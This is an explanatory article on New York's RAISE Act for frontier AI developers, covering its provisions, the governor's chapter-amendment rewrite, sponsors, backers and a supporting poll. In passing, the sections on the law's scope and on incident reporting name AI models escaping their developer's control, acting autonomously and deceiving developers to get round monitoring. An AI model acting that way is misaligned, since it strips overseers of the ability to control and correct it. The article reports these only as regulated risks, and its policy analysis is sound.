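# The campaign for New York's RAISE Act: sponsors, supporters, opponents and the governor's rewrite

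## What the RAISE Act regulates and how a New York bill becomes law

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law that regulates the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence models. It requires them to publish their plans for preventing disasters and to report serious incidents to the state within days. The Legislature passed the act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and the rewrite became law in March 2026. The name therefore refers to both the June bill and the final law, which replaced it and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

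### What the law covers

The final law applies to developers of "frontier models", which the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines as general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. A machine that performed a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach the threshold. Later rounds of training count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The threshold is a rough proxy for danger because it measures the computing used to train a model and does not directly measure what the model can do. The June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the same number but added conditions on cost, chiefly that the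 computing for the model had to cost more than $100 million.

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe in detail how the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models it hasn't released. Smaller frontier developers need only publish a short report with each new model and report incidents to the state. Only large developers can be fined for failing to publish or report. When the June bill passed, MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, listed OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the developers the bill would cover.

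Lawmakers had rare and very large disasters in mind, not the everyday harms of, say, biased hiring software. By "catastrophic risk" the final law means a real and foreseeable danger that a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The disaster must also come about by one of the routes that the law lists:

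- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A risk does not count if it comes from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The June bill set its threshold at 100 people, and the ways the harm could come about were similar but not identical.

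A developer that learns of a "critical safety incident" has 72 hours to report it to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority. Most of the incidents the Act lists involve actual injury or death. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

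On the day the Senate passed the bill, its Senate sponsor, Gounardes (2025), compared it to seatbelts and airbags in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*. The comparison suits the June bill better than the final law, because the June bill forbade companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law mostly lets companies choose their own precautions, then requires them to follow what they have published.

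### The people and offices

Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, sponsored the bill in the Assembly, the lower house, and Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate. Hochul, also a Democrat, has been governor since 2021. The legislative leaders are the Assembly Speaker, Carl Heastie, and the Senate Majority Leader, Andrea Stewart-Cousins. Their consent matters both for bringing a bill to a vote and for making changes the governor asks for. Letitia James, the Attorney General and the state's chief lawyer, is the official who can sue a developer for breaking the law. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will house a new office that receives incident reports and can write further rules.

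### From introduction to the floor vote

A New York bill usually starts as two identical bills, one in each house, with separate numbers. RAISE was A6453 in the Assembly and S6953 in the Senate. Sponsors may amend a bill as often as they like, and each amended version, or print, adds a letter to the number. The New York City Bar Association's glossary, *New York State Legislative Process*, explains that the first amendment produces the A print and the second the B print. Prints of the same bill can differ greatly. The A print of RAISE, which the New York State Senate published on 3 June 2025, required yearly audits by an outside party and protected employees who reported dangers, but the B print six days later had neither provision.

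Both houses must pass the same text, so once one house has passed its version, the other substitutes that version for its own and votes on it. According to PRIA's bill tracker record, *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models*, the Senate passed the B print of RAISE by 58 votes to 1 on 12 June 2025, and the Assembly substituted and passed it within hours.

### Delivery, the deadline and the pocket veto

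After New York's Legislature passes a bill, months can go by before the governor signs or vetoes it, because the governor's time to decide starts only when the Legislature physically delivers the bill. The constitution sets no date for delivery. By long custom, legislative leaders wait until the governor asks for a bill, although they can force the timing, as the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025) pointed out. MultiState gives the example of a ban on non-compete agreements that lawmakers passed in June 2023, which Hochul called for on 22 December and vetoed. RAISE waited 180 days, from 12 June to 9 December 2025.

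After a bill is delivered, the governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it. If the governor does nothing in that time, the bill becomes law without a signature, according to the state constitution as published by the New York State Senate. Once the Legislature has adjourned for good at the end of its yearly session, the governor has thirty days instead, and doing nothing kills the bill. This is called a pocket veto, and it requires no explanation. According to *Hochul’s year-end vetoes and signatures* (2025), a roundup in the New York politics magazine City & State, the ten-day rule applied to the December bills, and 19 December was the deadline for nearly everything on Hochul's desk. Under that rule, the June bill would have become law exactly as the Legislature wrote it if Hochul had done nothing, so she had to sign it, veto it or strike a deal.

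A two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto. The Senate had passed RAISE by far more than that, but that margin did not make an override likely. New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) called overrides unheard of in Albany and expected none, even for the sixty or so vetoed bills that had passed unanimously. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025) reported that Senate Democrats had lost their two-thirds majority, so an override would now need Republican votes.

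### The chapter amendment

Instead of simply signing or vetoing a bill, a New York governor can negotiate changes to it, as Hochul did with RAISE. The governor's staff send the sponsors a redline, a copy of the bill with the changes they want marked on it. If the two sides agree, the governor signs the original bill and issues an approval memo that outlines the changes, and the Legislature promises to pass a second bill making them in its next session. The second bill is called a "chapter amendment" because each signed bill becomes a numbered "chapter" of that year's laws. These amendments range from a corrected cross-reference to a new law under the old title. The RAISE amendment was near the larger end of that range, since it repealed the whole article that the June bill had created and replaced it with another. City & State reported that Hochul had first proposed a version even closer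 to a copy of California's law.

Until the second bill passes, the first one is the law. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) explains this with an invented campaign-finance bill, but RAISE is a real example. The June bill was to take effect ninety days after it became law, which works out to 19 March 2026. According to PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*, Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March. Going by these dates, the stricter text was in force for eight days.

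Hochul negotiates amendments to roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, according to MultiState, which doesn't give a period. The figure seems to come from *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, an investigation for the news site New York Focus. In it, Bragg and Mellins (2024) found the same share and said it was twice that of her predecessor, Andrew Cuomo. They published in January 2024, so their count can cover only her first years in office. The rate has varied. In 2021, she negotiated amendments to more than 150 of nearly 900 bills, or about one in six, according to New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2024* (2025). In 2025, when she amended RAISE, the share was lower, at about one in ten. She vetoed or amended 228 of 856 bills that year, and 140 of those were vetoes, which leaves 88 amended.

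No law binds the Legislature to pass the second bill as promised, and if it broke its word, the original bill would remain law. Yet Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had stopped or vetoed. In 2019, after Democrats took the Senate from Republicans, the new majority still helped pass six amendments to bills from the year before. This was an easy test, because the original bills had all passed with almost no opposition. MultiState's explanation is that no legislature has dared to find out what would happen if it did not pass an amendment. The most likely reason is that the governor and the Legislature deal with each other every year. If lawmakers broke a promise, the governor would have little reason to sign a bill on one again, and she could veto the next batch outright. She also has more power than lawmakers in state budget negotiations, which take place in the same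 months that most chapter amendments pass. Richard Gottfried, who spent 52 years in the Assembly, told Bragg and Mellins that governors have "bigger bombs" than legislators do. He was talking about overrides, but the same imbalance applies to chapter amendments.

### A second chance for lobbyists

This procedure gives opponents who lost the vote in June a second chance. They have about six months to persuade the governor's office, which can demand changes in return for a signature, and they no longer need to win over a majority of 213 legislators. Supporters can lobby in those months too, but the legislature has already passed their bill, so they mostly risk having to make concessions.

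The governor, the two leaders, the sponsors and their staffs negotiate in private. Reinvent Albany notes that approval memos sometimes omit specifics and that the wording becomes public only when a legislator introduces the amendment. For RAISE, that happened on 6 January 2026, eighteen days after the signing. Letters to the governor's office about a bill go into its "bill jacket", a file that researchers can consult only after the governor has decided on the bill.

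Bragg and Mellins describe how closed talks changed the LLC Transparency Act, which the Legislature passed in 2023. The bill would have created a public database of the people behind limited liability companies. A real-estate lobbying group objected that the database could lead to identity theft. In the talks, Hochul's office got the public database removed, so that only law enforcement and regulators could see the information, even though the bill already let owners with privacy concerns apply for a waiver. Judith Enck, an environmental advocate who had advised two earlier governors, said the Hochul administration always used these talks to gut bills, never to strengthen them.

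Hochul replies that the Legislature passes hundreds of bills in little more than a week each June, with no time to negotiate beforehand, and that her amendments are compromises that save bills she might otherwise veto. Brad Hoylman-Sigal, the Manhattan senator who sponsored the LLC bill and later co-sponsored RAISE, also preferred an amendment to a veto, since a sponsor can try for the rest later. But he told Bragg and Mellins that there was "very little" discussion with Hochul's office during the session, and that negotiating late in the year helped her avoid scrutiny from the press and the public. Advocates also worry that once a governor has signed even part of a bill, it is hard to build support for the parts she cut.

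### California's bills and the timeline

RAISE came after California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, in September 2024 following heavy lobbying by the technology industry. A year later, when the version of RAISE passed in June had not yet been sent to Governor Hochul, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law focused on transparency. Hochul modeled her rewrite on SB 53.

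- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 5 March 2025: Bores introduces RAISE in the Assembly.
- 27 March 2025: Gounardes introduces it in the Senate.
- 3 and 9 June 2025: the A and B prints of the Senate bill appear.
- 12 June 2025: both houses pass the B print.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 9 December 2025: the Legislature delivers RAISE to Hochul.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs it as Chapter 699, with Approval Memo 76.
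- 6 January 2026: Bores introduces the chapter amendment.
- 28 January 2026: the Senate passes the amendment, again by 58 votes to 1.
- 11 March 2026: the Assembly passes it.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs it as Chapter 96.
- 1 January 2027: the final law takes effect.

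## How the sponsors wrote the bill and passed it

Bores had given AI companies a draft of RAISE by about the autumn of 2024, around the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He kept the California bill's central requirement, that the biggest developers write and follow a safety plan, and left out the parts he thought most controversial. When he introduced the bill in March 2025, his memo listed four requirements for AI companies. The sponsors made more cuts that spring, and by the vote in June the bill no longer included two of the four.

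### The sponsors and their reasons

Bores has a master's degree in computer science, specializing in machine learning, and spent several years at the data-analysis company Palantir. He then worked at startups, including one that used AI models to help banks catch money laundering and terrorist financing, according to *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an October 2025 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, Government Technology's republication of a January 2025 MIT Technology Review story, called him the first Democrat in New York history with a computer science background, presumably meaning the first in elected office.

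Gounardes had previously won passage of measures to protect children online. He told Transformer that the lobbying against RAISE was the most intense he had seen since social media companies tried to stop those measures.

Bores has given two reasons for the bill. The first is the risk of extinction. Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*, published the week he introduced it, described his accompanying memo. He cited a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in frontier AI development, and a survey from the same year in which between a third and a half of top AI researchers saw a 10% chance of AI going rogue and endangering humanity. He called that level of risk unacceptable and wrote that the bill "just tries to reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally ...". He thought algorithmic discrimination and other everyday harms belonged in separate legislation,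 some of which he was also sponsoring.

The second reason, Bores told Transformer, was that companies had failed to live up to the spirit of the voluntary safety commitments leading AI developers made to the White House in 2023. He said they weren't doing the right safety checks and were releasing models without public safety cards, the documents in which a developer sets out how it tested a model. He thought a company facing quarterly targets or a funding round would always be tempted to take shortcuts, so the state had to set minimum standards for all of them. Transformer's article gives no examples of models or companies that fell short.

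The two reasons are compatible, since one explains why frontier models are worth worrying about and the other why voluntary promises aren't enough. But the second became more prominent as the bill advanced. MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025) quotes Bores's statement on passage, in which he said the bill "simply ensures that they keep their promises". That's an easier case to make to a legislator who finds talk of extinction far-fetched. But it understates what the bill did, which was to let the state fine a company for releasing a dangerous model even if the company had promised nothing.

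### Who saw the drafts

Bores told Transformer that he gave an early draft to the top AI companies the bill would affect, and a second draft in December 2024. Some replied with what he called "very substantive engagement", while others sent nothing. He singled out Californian venture capital groups, which he said had declined to exchange edits and later spent money to defeat the bill.

He didn't say which companies sent edits or what they asked for. He was speaking in October 2025, during a fight with the investors he was criticising, so his account of who had behaved reasonably calls for some caution. His claim that he consulted the companies is more reliable, because Pluribus News had reported it in March, before that fight began.

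It is less clear whether outside groups helped write the text. The official prints list only legislators, and Bores, in his account, mentions companies commenting on drafts but no advocacy group supplying one. Outside groups could still have contributed, because a New York sponsor can use their wording without recording it on the bill. The clearest outside source is California's SB 1047. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), which analyzed the bill as introduced, noted that its computing and cost thresholds were identical to those in the final version of SB 1047.

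### What they took from SB 1047

"Parts of the criticism were in good faith," Bores told MIT Technology Review while he was still working from an unpublished draft. Government Technology listed several parts of SB 1047 that the draft left out.

The best-known provision of SB 1047 that Bores dropped was the shutdown requirement, often called a kill switch. Developers would have had to be able to halt all operations of a model. Critics said this threatened open-source models, since a developer can't switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. SB 1047 had an exemption for such models, but the argument continued. Bores avoided it by dropping the requirement.

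He also dropped a publicly owned computing cluster for AI projects in the public interest and the Board of Frontier Models, a new state body that would have approved updates to the definitions and rules. Leaving out the board made the bill smaller and cheaper, but it meant that changing the thresholds in RAISE would take another law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank that followed the state bills, critics in the SB 1047 debate had warned that a threshold nobody could update would go out of date, catching routine models while missing small ones that efficient training had made dangerous.

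Another change concerned companies that build on other people's models. National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) pointed out that RAISE did not hold a company liable for simply adding a layer on top of a frontier model. This is mostly because of the cost thresholds. A startup that adapts an existing model for hospital records, for example, spends far less than $100 million on computing.

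As introduced, RAISE kept the safety plan, the yearly outside audit and the protection for employees who raise alarms from California's SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, published the first version of his second attempt, SB 53, about a week before Bores introduced RAISE. It kept the employee protections and the computing cluster but left out safety reporting. MultiState described the two provisions he kept as among the less controversial in the old bill. Three months later, the New York sponsors dropped the employee protections from RAISE.

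### What the June bill required

The bill applied to "large developers". The B print, which the New York State Senate passed, defined these as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. Accredited universities were exempt for academic research. A company that bought the full rights to a model also took on the developer's duties. The bill had no revenue test, so it could apply to a company with no sales. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, the startup run by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever.

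A model could qualify as a frontier model by meeting the test of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or by being distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's output so that it picks up similar abilities. AI companies often make the cheaper versions of their flagship products this way, and the rule kept those versions under the law.

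MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) mentioned, in connection with the bill's distillation rule, that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, of distilling its models. But a newcomer that distilled a leading model for $6 million would have had no duties under the bill. It would have made a frontier model, but its total spending would have been far short of the $100 million needed to count as a large developer.

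The bill counted harm as "critical harm" only if it came about in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. In both cases, the developer's use, storage or release of the model had to have caused or materially enabled the harm. When another person inflicted the harm, the bill attributed it to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, that person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable result of those activities, and a different design or better safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

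Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to have a written safety and security protocol in place. The protocol had to:

- describe reasonable protections that would, if they worked, appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm;
- describe the cybersecurity that would keep intruders, including sophisticated ones, from stealing or misusing the model;
- set out in detail how the company tests whether the model poses an unreasonable risk, including whether it could evade the control of its developer or user;
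- name senior staff responsible for compliance.

The company had to publish the protocol, but could redact trade secrets and some other material. It had to give the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, on request, a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. It had to record its tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Once a year it had to review the protocol against changes in its models and in industry practice.

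The bill's strictest rule barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deploying included a company's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance, so a company could not avoid the ban by keeping a dangerous model in-house. The text did not mention the company's own assessment of the risk, so the Attorney General could have argued that a release was illegal even if every internal test had found no problem. Transformer and MultiState both described the ban more narrowly, as applying when the company itself found the risk unreasonable.

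The bill left the meaning of "unreasonable" to be settled later. Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer that, as with many laws, much would depend on how the Attorney General interpreted the word "reasonable". The vagueness could let the standard rise as safety practice improved, but it could also leave a developer unsure on launch day whether it was breaking the law.

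Developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident" to the Attorney General and the homeland security division. The clock started when the company learned of the incident, or learned enough to believe reasonably that one had happened. Actual critical harm counted, but so did four kinds of warning sign, provided they gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk:

- a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request;
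- the theft, leak or escape of a model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a model.

A company whose weights were stolen would therefore have had to report the theft before anyone used them to hurt people.

Only the Attorney General could sue under the bill, though it left private citizens' rights under other laws alone. She could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, and she could ask a court to order a company to stop. The fines were for breaking the duties above. A company could be fined even if nobody was hurt, and a disaster was not in itself a violation. National Law Review misread the fines as penalties for when a model causes mass death or huge losses.

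### What the sponsors cut between March and June

The March print, which the New York State Senate publishes alongside the later ones, was longer and in most respects tougher.

| | March 2025 print | June bill (B print) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year, with a published report | None |
| Employees who report dangers | Protected from retaliation; up to $10,000 each if the company retaliates | No provision |
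| Before training a first frontier model | Write and publish a partial protocol | No duty until deployment |
| Computing that counts towards cost | All computing used in training | The final training run only |
| Distilled models | Covered at any cost | Covered above $5 million |
| Crimes by a model | With "limited" human intervention | With "no meaningful" human intervention |
| Harm inflicted by someone else | Attributed if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Attributed only if the three conditions above are met |
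| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of total computing cost | $10 million and $30 million |
| Corporate structures set up to avoid liability | Court could hold affiliates jointly liable | No provision |
| Who receives the protocol and incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General and homeland security division |

The bill's largest loss was the annual independent audit that the March version required. The auditor would have seen a company's unredacted documents, listed any breaches and assessed whether the executives in charge of compliance had real authority. Without the auditor, the state would have to rely on the company's own account unless the Attorney General asked questions.

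Some changes made the bill stricter. The June version added a second state agency, counted actual critical harm as a reportable incident, and required companies to test whether a model could evade control. It kept the ban on deploying a dangerous model word for word.

The March bill capped fines at 5% of a developer's spending on frontier-model computing for a first violation and 15% for a repeat violation, while the June bill set the caps at $10 million and $30 million. The change lowered the maximum fines for developers that had spent more than $200 million and raised them for those that had spent less. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum fell from $50 million to $10 million for a first violation and from $150 million to $30 million for a repeat. For one that had spent $120 million, the maximum for a first violation rose from $6 million to $10 million. The change may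 also have had a practical reason, since the percentages depended on a cost figure that companies were to submit with their yearly audit, and the June bill had no audit.

The bill kept the audit and the employee protections until the B print of 9 June, which removed them three days before the vote. The state constitution normally requires a bill to sit on legislators' desks in its final form for three legislative days, so 9 June was close to the last moment for changes. The timing suggests that the removals were final concessions to get the bill to the floor, but the documents don't show who asked for them.

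Bores did explain one of the cuts, telling MultiState that his office believed New York's labor law already covered "most (if not all)" of the conduct in the employee section. That qualification matters because the March version of the section was unusually broad. It covered contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk, and it protected a warning about a danger even if the company was complying with the law.

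MultiState reported that the audit requirement had raised concerns about cost and effectiveness for developers, but did not say which developers had complained or whether their complaints decided the matter. Unluckily for the sponsors, the expert group that Newsom had set up after vetoing SB 1047 recommended third-party audits in its final report, published days after the vote.

### Committees and votes

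The bill spent more than two months in the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee. According to the legislative tracker Plural Policy (2025), Bores's A print appeared on 16 May, and the committee sent the bill to the Codes Committee on 29 May. After the B print, it went to Ways and Means on 11 June and to Rules on 12 June. The Senate's Internet and Technology Committee had held the bill since March. On 12 June the Senate moved it to Rules, which approved it 20 to 0, according to PRIA. The full Senate voted the same day.

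The Senate didn't debate it. The New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the official transcript for 12 June, places RAISE between a property-tax exemption for a Nassau County applicant and another property-tax bill. The clerk called the roll, and Gounardes was the only senator to speak. He told colleagues that no law required AI companies to have a safety plan and that RAISE would be the first in the country to do so. (California got there first, with SB 53.)

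Gounardes's speech oversold the bill in one respect. He cited a New York Times op-ed by the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and paraphrased it as a plea for government to require safety plans, guardrails and a "pull-the-plug contingency plan". He said the Senate was doing that with RAISE, but the bill did not require a pull-the-plug plan, and Bores had left the shutdown rule out on purpose. Gounardes also said that AI was already "fully capable" of helping to create chemical and biological weapons, whereas Bores had said in January, in the Government Technology article, that the bill was not about any model that then existed.

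The Senate passed RAISE 58 to 1. Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, cast the only vote against and gave no reason. No Republican senator opposed the bill, and two, George Borrello and Anthony Palumbo, were already among the sponsors of the Senate's B print. Republicans including Keith Brown, Josh Jensen and Michael Tannousis had signed on to the Assembly version. As early as January, Edward Ra, a Republican assemblyman who co-chaired a caucus of younger legislators with Bores, had said he had no general problem with requiring safety plans.

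The margin is good evidence that the bill did not divide the Senate along party lines, but weaker evidence of how firmly senators supported it. The transcript shows them passing several other bills around the same time by 59 to 0 or 58 to 1, including two on widows' pension claims. Senators had not yet had to choose publicly between RAISE and a determined opponent.

In the June 2025 transcript, the clerk reads out a vote of 58 to 1 on Senate Print 6953-B. Secondary reports give the same count for the Senate's January 2026 vote on the chapter amendment. The transcript doesn't confirm that count, so the two votes may have been identical or the reports may have repeated the June figure by mistake.

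For the Assembly's vote later that day, Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) records the passage but gives no tally or party breakdown.

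## The groups that backed the bill and what they did

Supporters of RAISE included people worried about human extinction and dancers concerned about their jobs. AI safety groups helped shape the bill before it passed. Critics of big technology companies also campaigned for it, and in December they organised a letter from parents as part of a last appeal to Hochul. By then, some supporters were asking for protections that the bill did not contain.

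### AI safety groups

Encode, a small national group that lobbies for AI laws, has the best-documented role in the bill of any outside organisation. Zeff (2025), in *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*, reported that Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, had worked on both RAISE and California's earlier SB 1047. "Worked on" could mean drafting, lobbying or both, so it is unclear from this whether Encode supplied any of the text. Zeff also called the June vote a win for an AI safety movement that had lost ground to Silicon Valley and the Trump administration.

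On its website, Encode claims less credit for RAISE than for SB 53, saying that it "helped pass" the New York law but "formally sponsored" the California one. Part of the difference is procedural, because California recognises outside groups as sponsors of a bill, while the official text of a New York bill lists only legislators. Encode is also not a New York organisation. Seven of the ten people on its 2026 staff list are in Washington and none is in New York.

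Encode says it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies. It relies on foundations and on individual donors, whom it doesn't name. It lists the Heising-Simons, Archewell and We Are Family foundations, America's Promise Alliance, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Most of these are general charities or youth funders. The Future of Life Institute is closer to the bill's subject, since it published the 2023 pause letter that Bores cited in his memo, but that doesn't show it had any say over the bill.

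Other safety groups mostly played minor roles in the campaign. After the vote, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* explained what the bill would require and said it would be the most significant state AI law in the country if Hochul signed it.

These groups already had allies outside AI safety. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* noted that more than 20 organisations signed a letter in June 2025 urging Congress to pass a bill protecting AI employees who report dangers. They included two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. The New York sponsors had dropped their own employee protections that month, so some of RAISE's supporters were asking Congress for something that RAISE no longer offered. But signing the letter did not commit anyone to RAISE, and the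 Secure AI Project's part in the New York campaign remains unclear.

### Technology critics, parents and workers

The day after Hochul signed the bill, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) wrote that it had supported RAISE throughout the year's session. It co-signed a coalition letter on 17 November and organised the parents' letter of 12 December with ParentsTogether, an advocacy group for families. Its releases about RAISE do not list its donors.

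Transformer counted labour groups among the bill's backers in October but named none of them. Dance/NYC, an organisation that speaks for workers, gave its reasons in a November alert, *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025). It asked readers to email the governor because dance workers needed protection from the theft of their creative work and from replacement by AI, though the June bill addressed neither problem. It also told readers that the bill protected whistleblowers and required third-party audits, although the sponsors had cut both provisions five months earlier.

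That mistake is understandable for a group that doesn't specialise in AI law, and Dance/NYC did present the bill as groundwork for stronger protections later. But its support is better evidence that cultural workers wanted AI regulation in general than that they wanted this bill.

### Startups, investors and researchers

Transformer and the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, both listed startups and investors among the supporters, but again without names, so it is unclear how many companies were involved or whether any built large models. Support from startups and investors was useful to the sponsors because the investors fighting the bill said they were defending startups.

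The biggest developers had less reason to join the bill's backers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press. But Transformer reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had raised concerns about RAISE in June, including that some key definitions were too broad or unclear.

The best-known individual supporter was Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. Zeff's article also named Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, as a supporter. Their backing made it harder to dismiss the dangers as science fiction. It carries less weight on legal questions, such as whether a court could apply the phrase "unreasonable risk", because computer scientists have no special expertise in law.

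The two sides' spending is hard to compare. Transformer reviewed state disclosure records and reported lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for one group opposed to the bill, but gave no comparable figure for any supporter. Supporters may have spent much less, as the sponsors implied when they complained of money "drowning out" the debate, but figures from only one side can't establish that.

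### Letters, petitions and telephone calls

The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters sent to legislators while they were considering the bill, and 73 of them supported it. The writers included AI safety groups, startups, venture capital firms and independent AI experts.

The count of letters to legislators shows that supporters were better organised in the spring. It doesn't show how many people backed each letter, and it leaves out the period after the June vote, when opponents did much of their work. For example, one group's advertising against RAISE and other New York bills began in June.

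After the vote, supporters turned to Hochul as well. One online petition, *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act*, supplied a ready-made letter with the subject line "Don't Water Down the RAISE Act". The petition's description of the bill matches the pollster's article about the 84% figure almost word for word, including the examples of disruption to the power grid and automated criminal activity. Signatures on a text like this measure how many people a campaign reached but are weak evidence of what the signers knew about the bill.

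The bill reached Hochul on 9 December, and Field (2025), in *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*, reported that she proposed a near-total rewrite that week. On 12 December, more than 150 parents sent her a letter asking her to sign the bill as the Legislature had passed it. They wrote that some of them had lost children to the harms of AI chatbots and social media.

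Three days later, the Tech Oversight Project's *New York Parents, Young People Mount Final Push for Gov. Hochul* (2025) publicised the letter alongside a Buffalo News opinion article by Matthew Steves and Kate Francke. Steves and Francke argued that AI companies should be held to the same standards of accountability as students.

A member of LessWrong, an internet forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, also urged New Yorkers to call Governor Hochul that week and ask her to keep the provisions that went further than SB 53. The writer did not know whether a handful of calls would make a difference. By then the main question was how much of the June bill would survive, so a caller who named a provision gave her staff more useful information than one who only asked her to sign.

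### The 84% poll

The figure supporters cited most was that 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill. It comes from the polling firm Beacon Research, which interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May and found that 8% opposed RAISE. The firm's head, Matthew Shelter, announced the results in an article, *NEW POLL*, on 9 June, three days before the vote (Shelter, 2025).

| Group | Support for RAISE |
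|---|---|
| Democrats | 87% |
| Republicans | 82% |
| Unaffiliated voters | 71% |
| New York City | 87% |
| Suburbs | 82% |
| Upstate | 83% |
| Black voters | 97% |
| White voters | 90% |
| Hispanic voters | 79% |

The article is labeled "sponsored content" but doesn't name the sponsor of either the article or the survey. Shelter had worked for many years with the campaign committee of the Assembly's Democrats, whose members included Bores. This doesn't make the result false, but the number first appeared as part of a case for passing the bill, and Shelter told legislators that voters would reward them for supporting it.

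The article also doesn't give the poll question, which is a bigger problem. Support for a proposal can depend heavily on how the interviewer describes it, especially when most people have never heard of it. Shelter described RAISE to his readers as a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks, add reasonable safeguards if the tests found serious threats, and answer to the Attorney General if they failed to do so. Few people would object to that, so 84% support is not surprising if respondents heard something similar, with no mention of possible costs or the opponents' arguments.

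Such margins can be common. In another Beacon survey, 86% of 1,004 registered voters supported Hochul's plan to change the car insurance system, amNewYork reported.

The figures for racial groups are also hard to reconcile with the total. Support was at least 84% among white and Black voters, but lower among Hispanic voters. For these three groups alone to average 84%, Hispanic voters would have had to make up more than half the sample. Otherwise, support must have been far lower among voters from other backgrounds, for whom the article gives no figure. The mismatch could have an innocent explanation, such as how the firm sorted or weighted respondents, but it's a reason not to rely on the subgroup results.

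Shelter gave a "credibility interval" of plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. Pollsters often use that term for online surveys that don't select respondents at random. In such surveys, the interval depends on how well the firm's statistical model makes the sample resemble the electorate, and it doesn't account for the effect of a slanted question.

Shelter also reported that Hochul's job approval had "jumped" to 54%, with 41% disapproving, and suggested that RAISE was another popular measure she could deliver. An independent poll, the Siena Research Institute's May *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025), found her ratings little changed. Siena interviewed 805 registered voters from 12 to 15 May, finishing on the day Beacon started. Two polls can differ through chance and method, but Siena's result does not support the idea of a surge.

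In July, the Siena Research Institute reported strong support for another bill the Legislature had just passed, which required state agencies to disclose their use of AI. That bill put no duties on AI developers, so the poll can't confirm the 84% figure, but it makes it more plausible that New Yorkers liked the idea of AI rules.

The Beacon survey is reasonable evidence that a large majority of voters approved of a bill like RAISE once someone had described it to them. It can't show that they had already heard of it, or that they cared enough to change their vote. Shelter reported that 64% would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported it, but people answering a question about a single issue don't have to weigh it against rent, crime or party loyalty.

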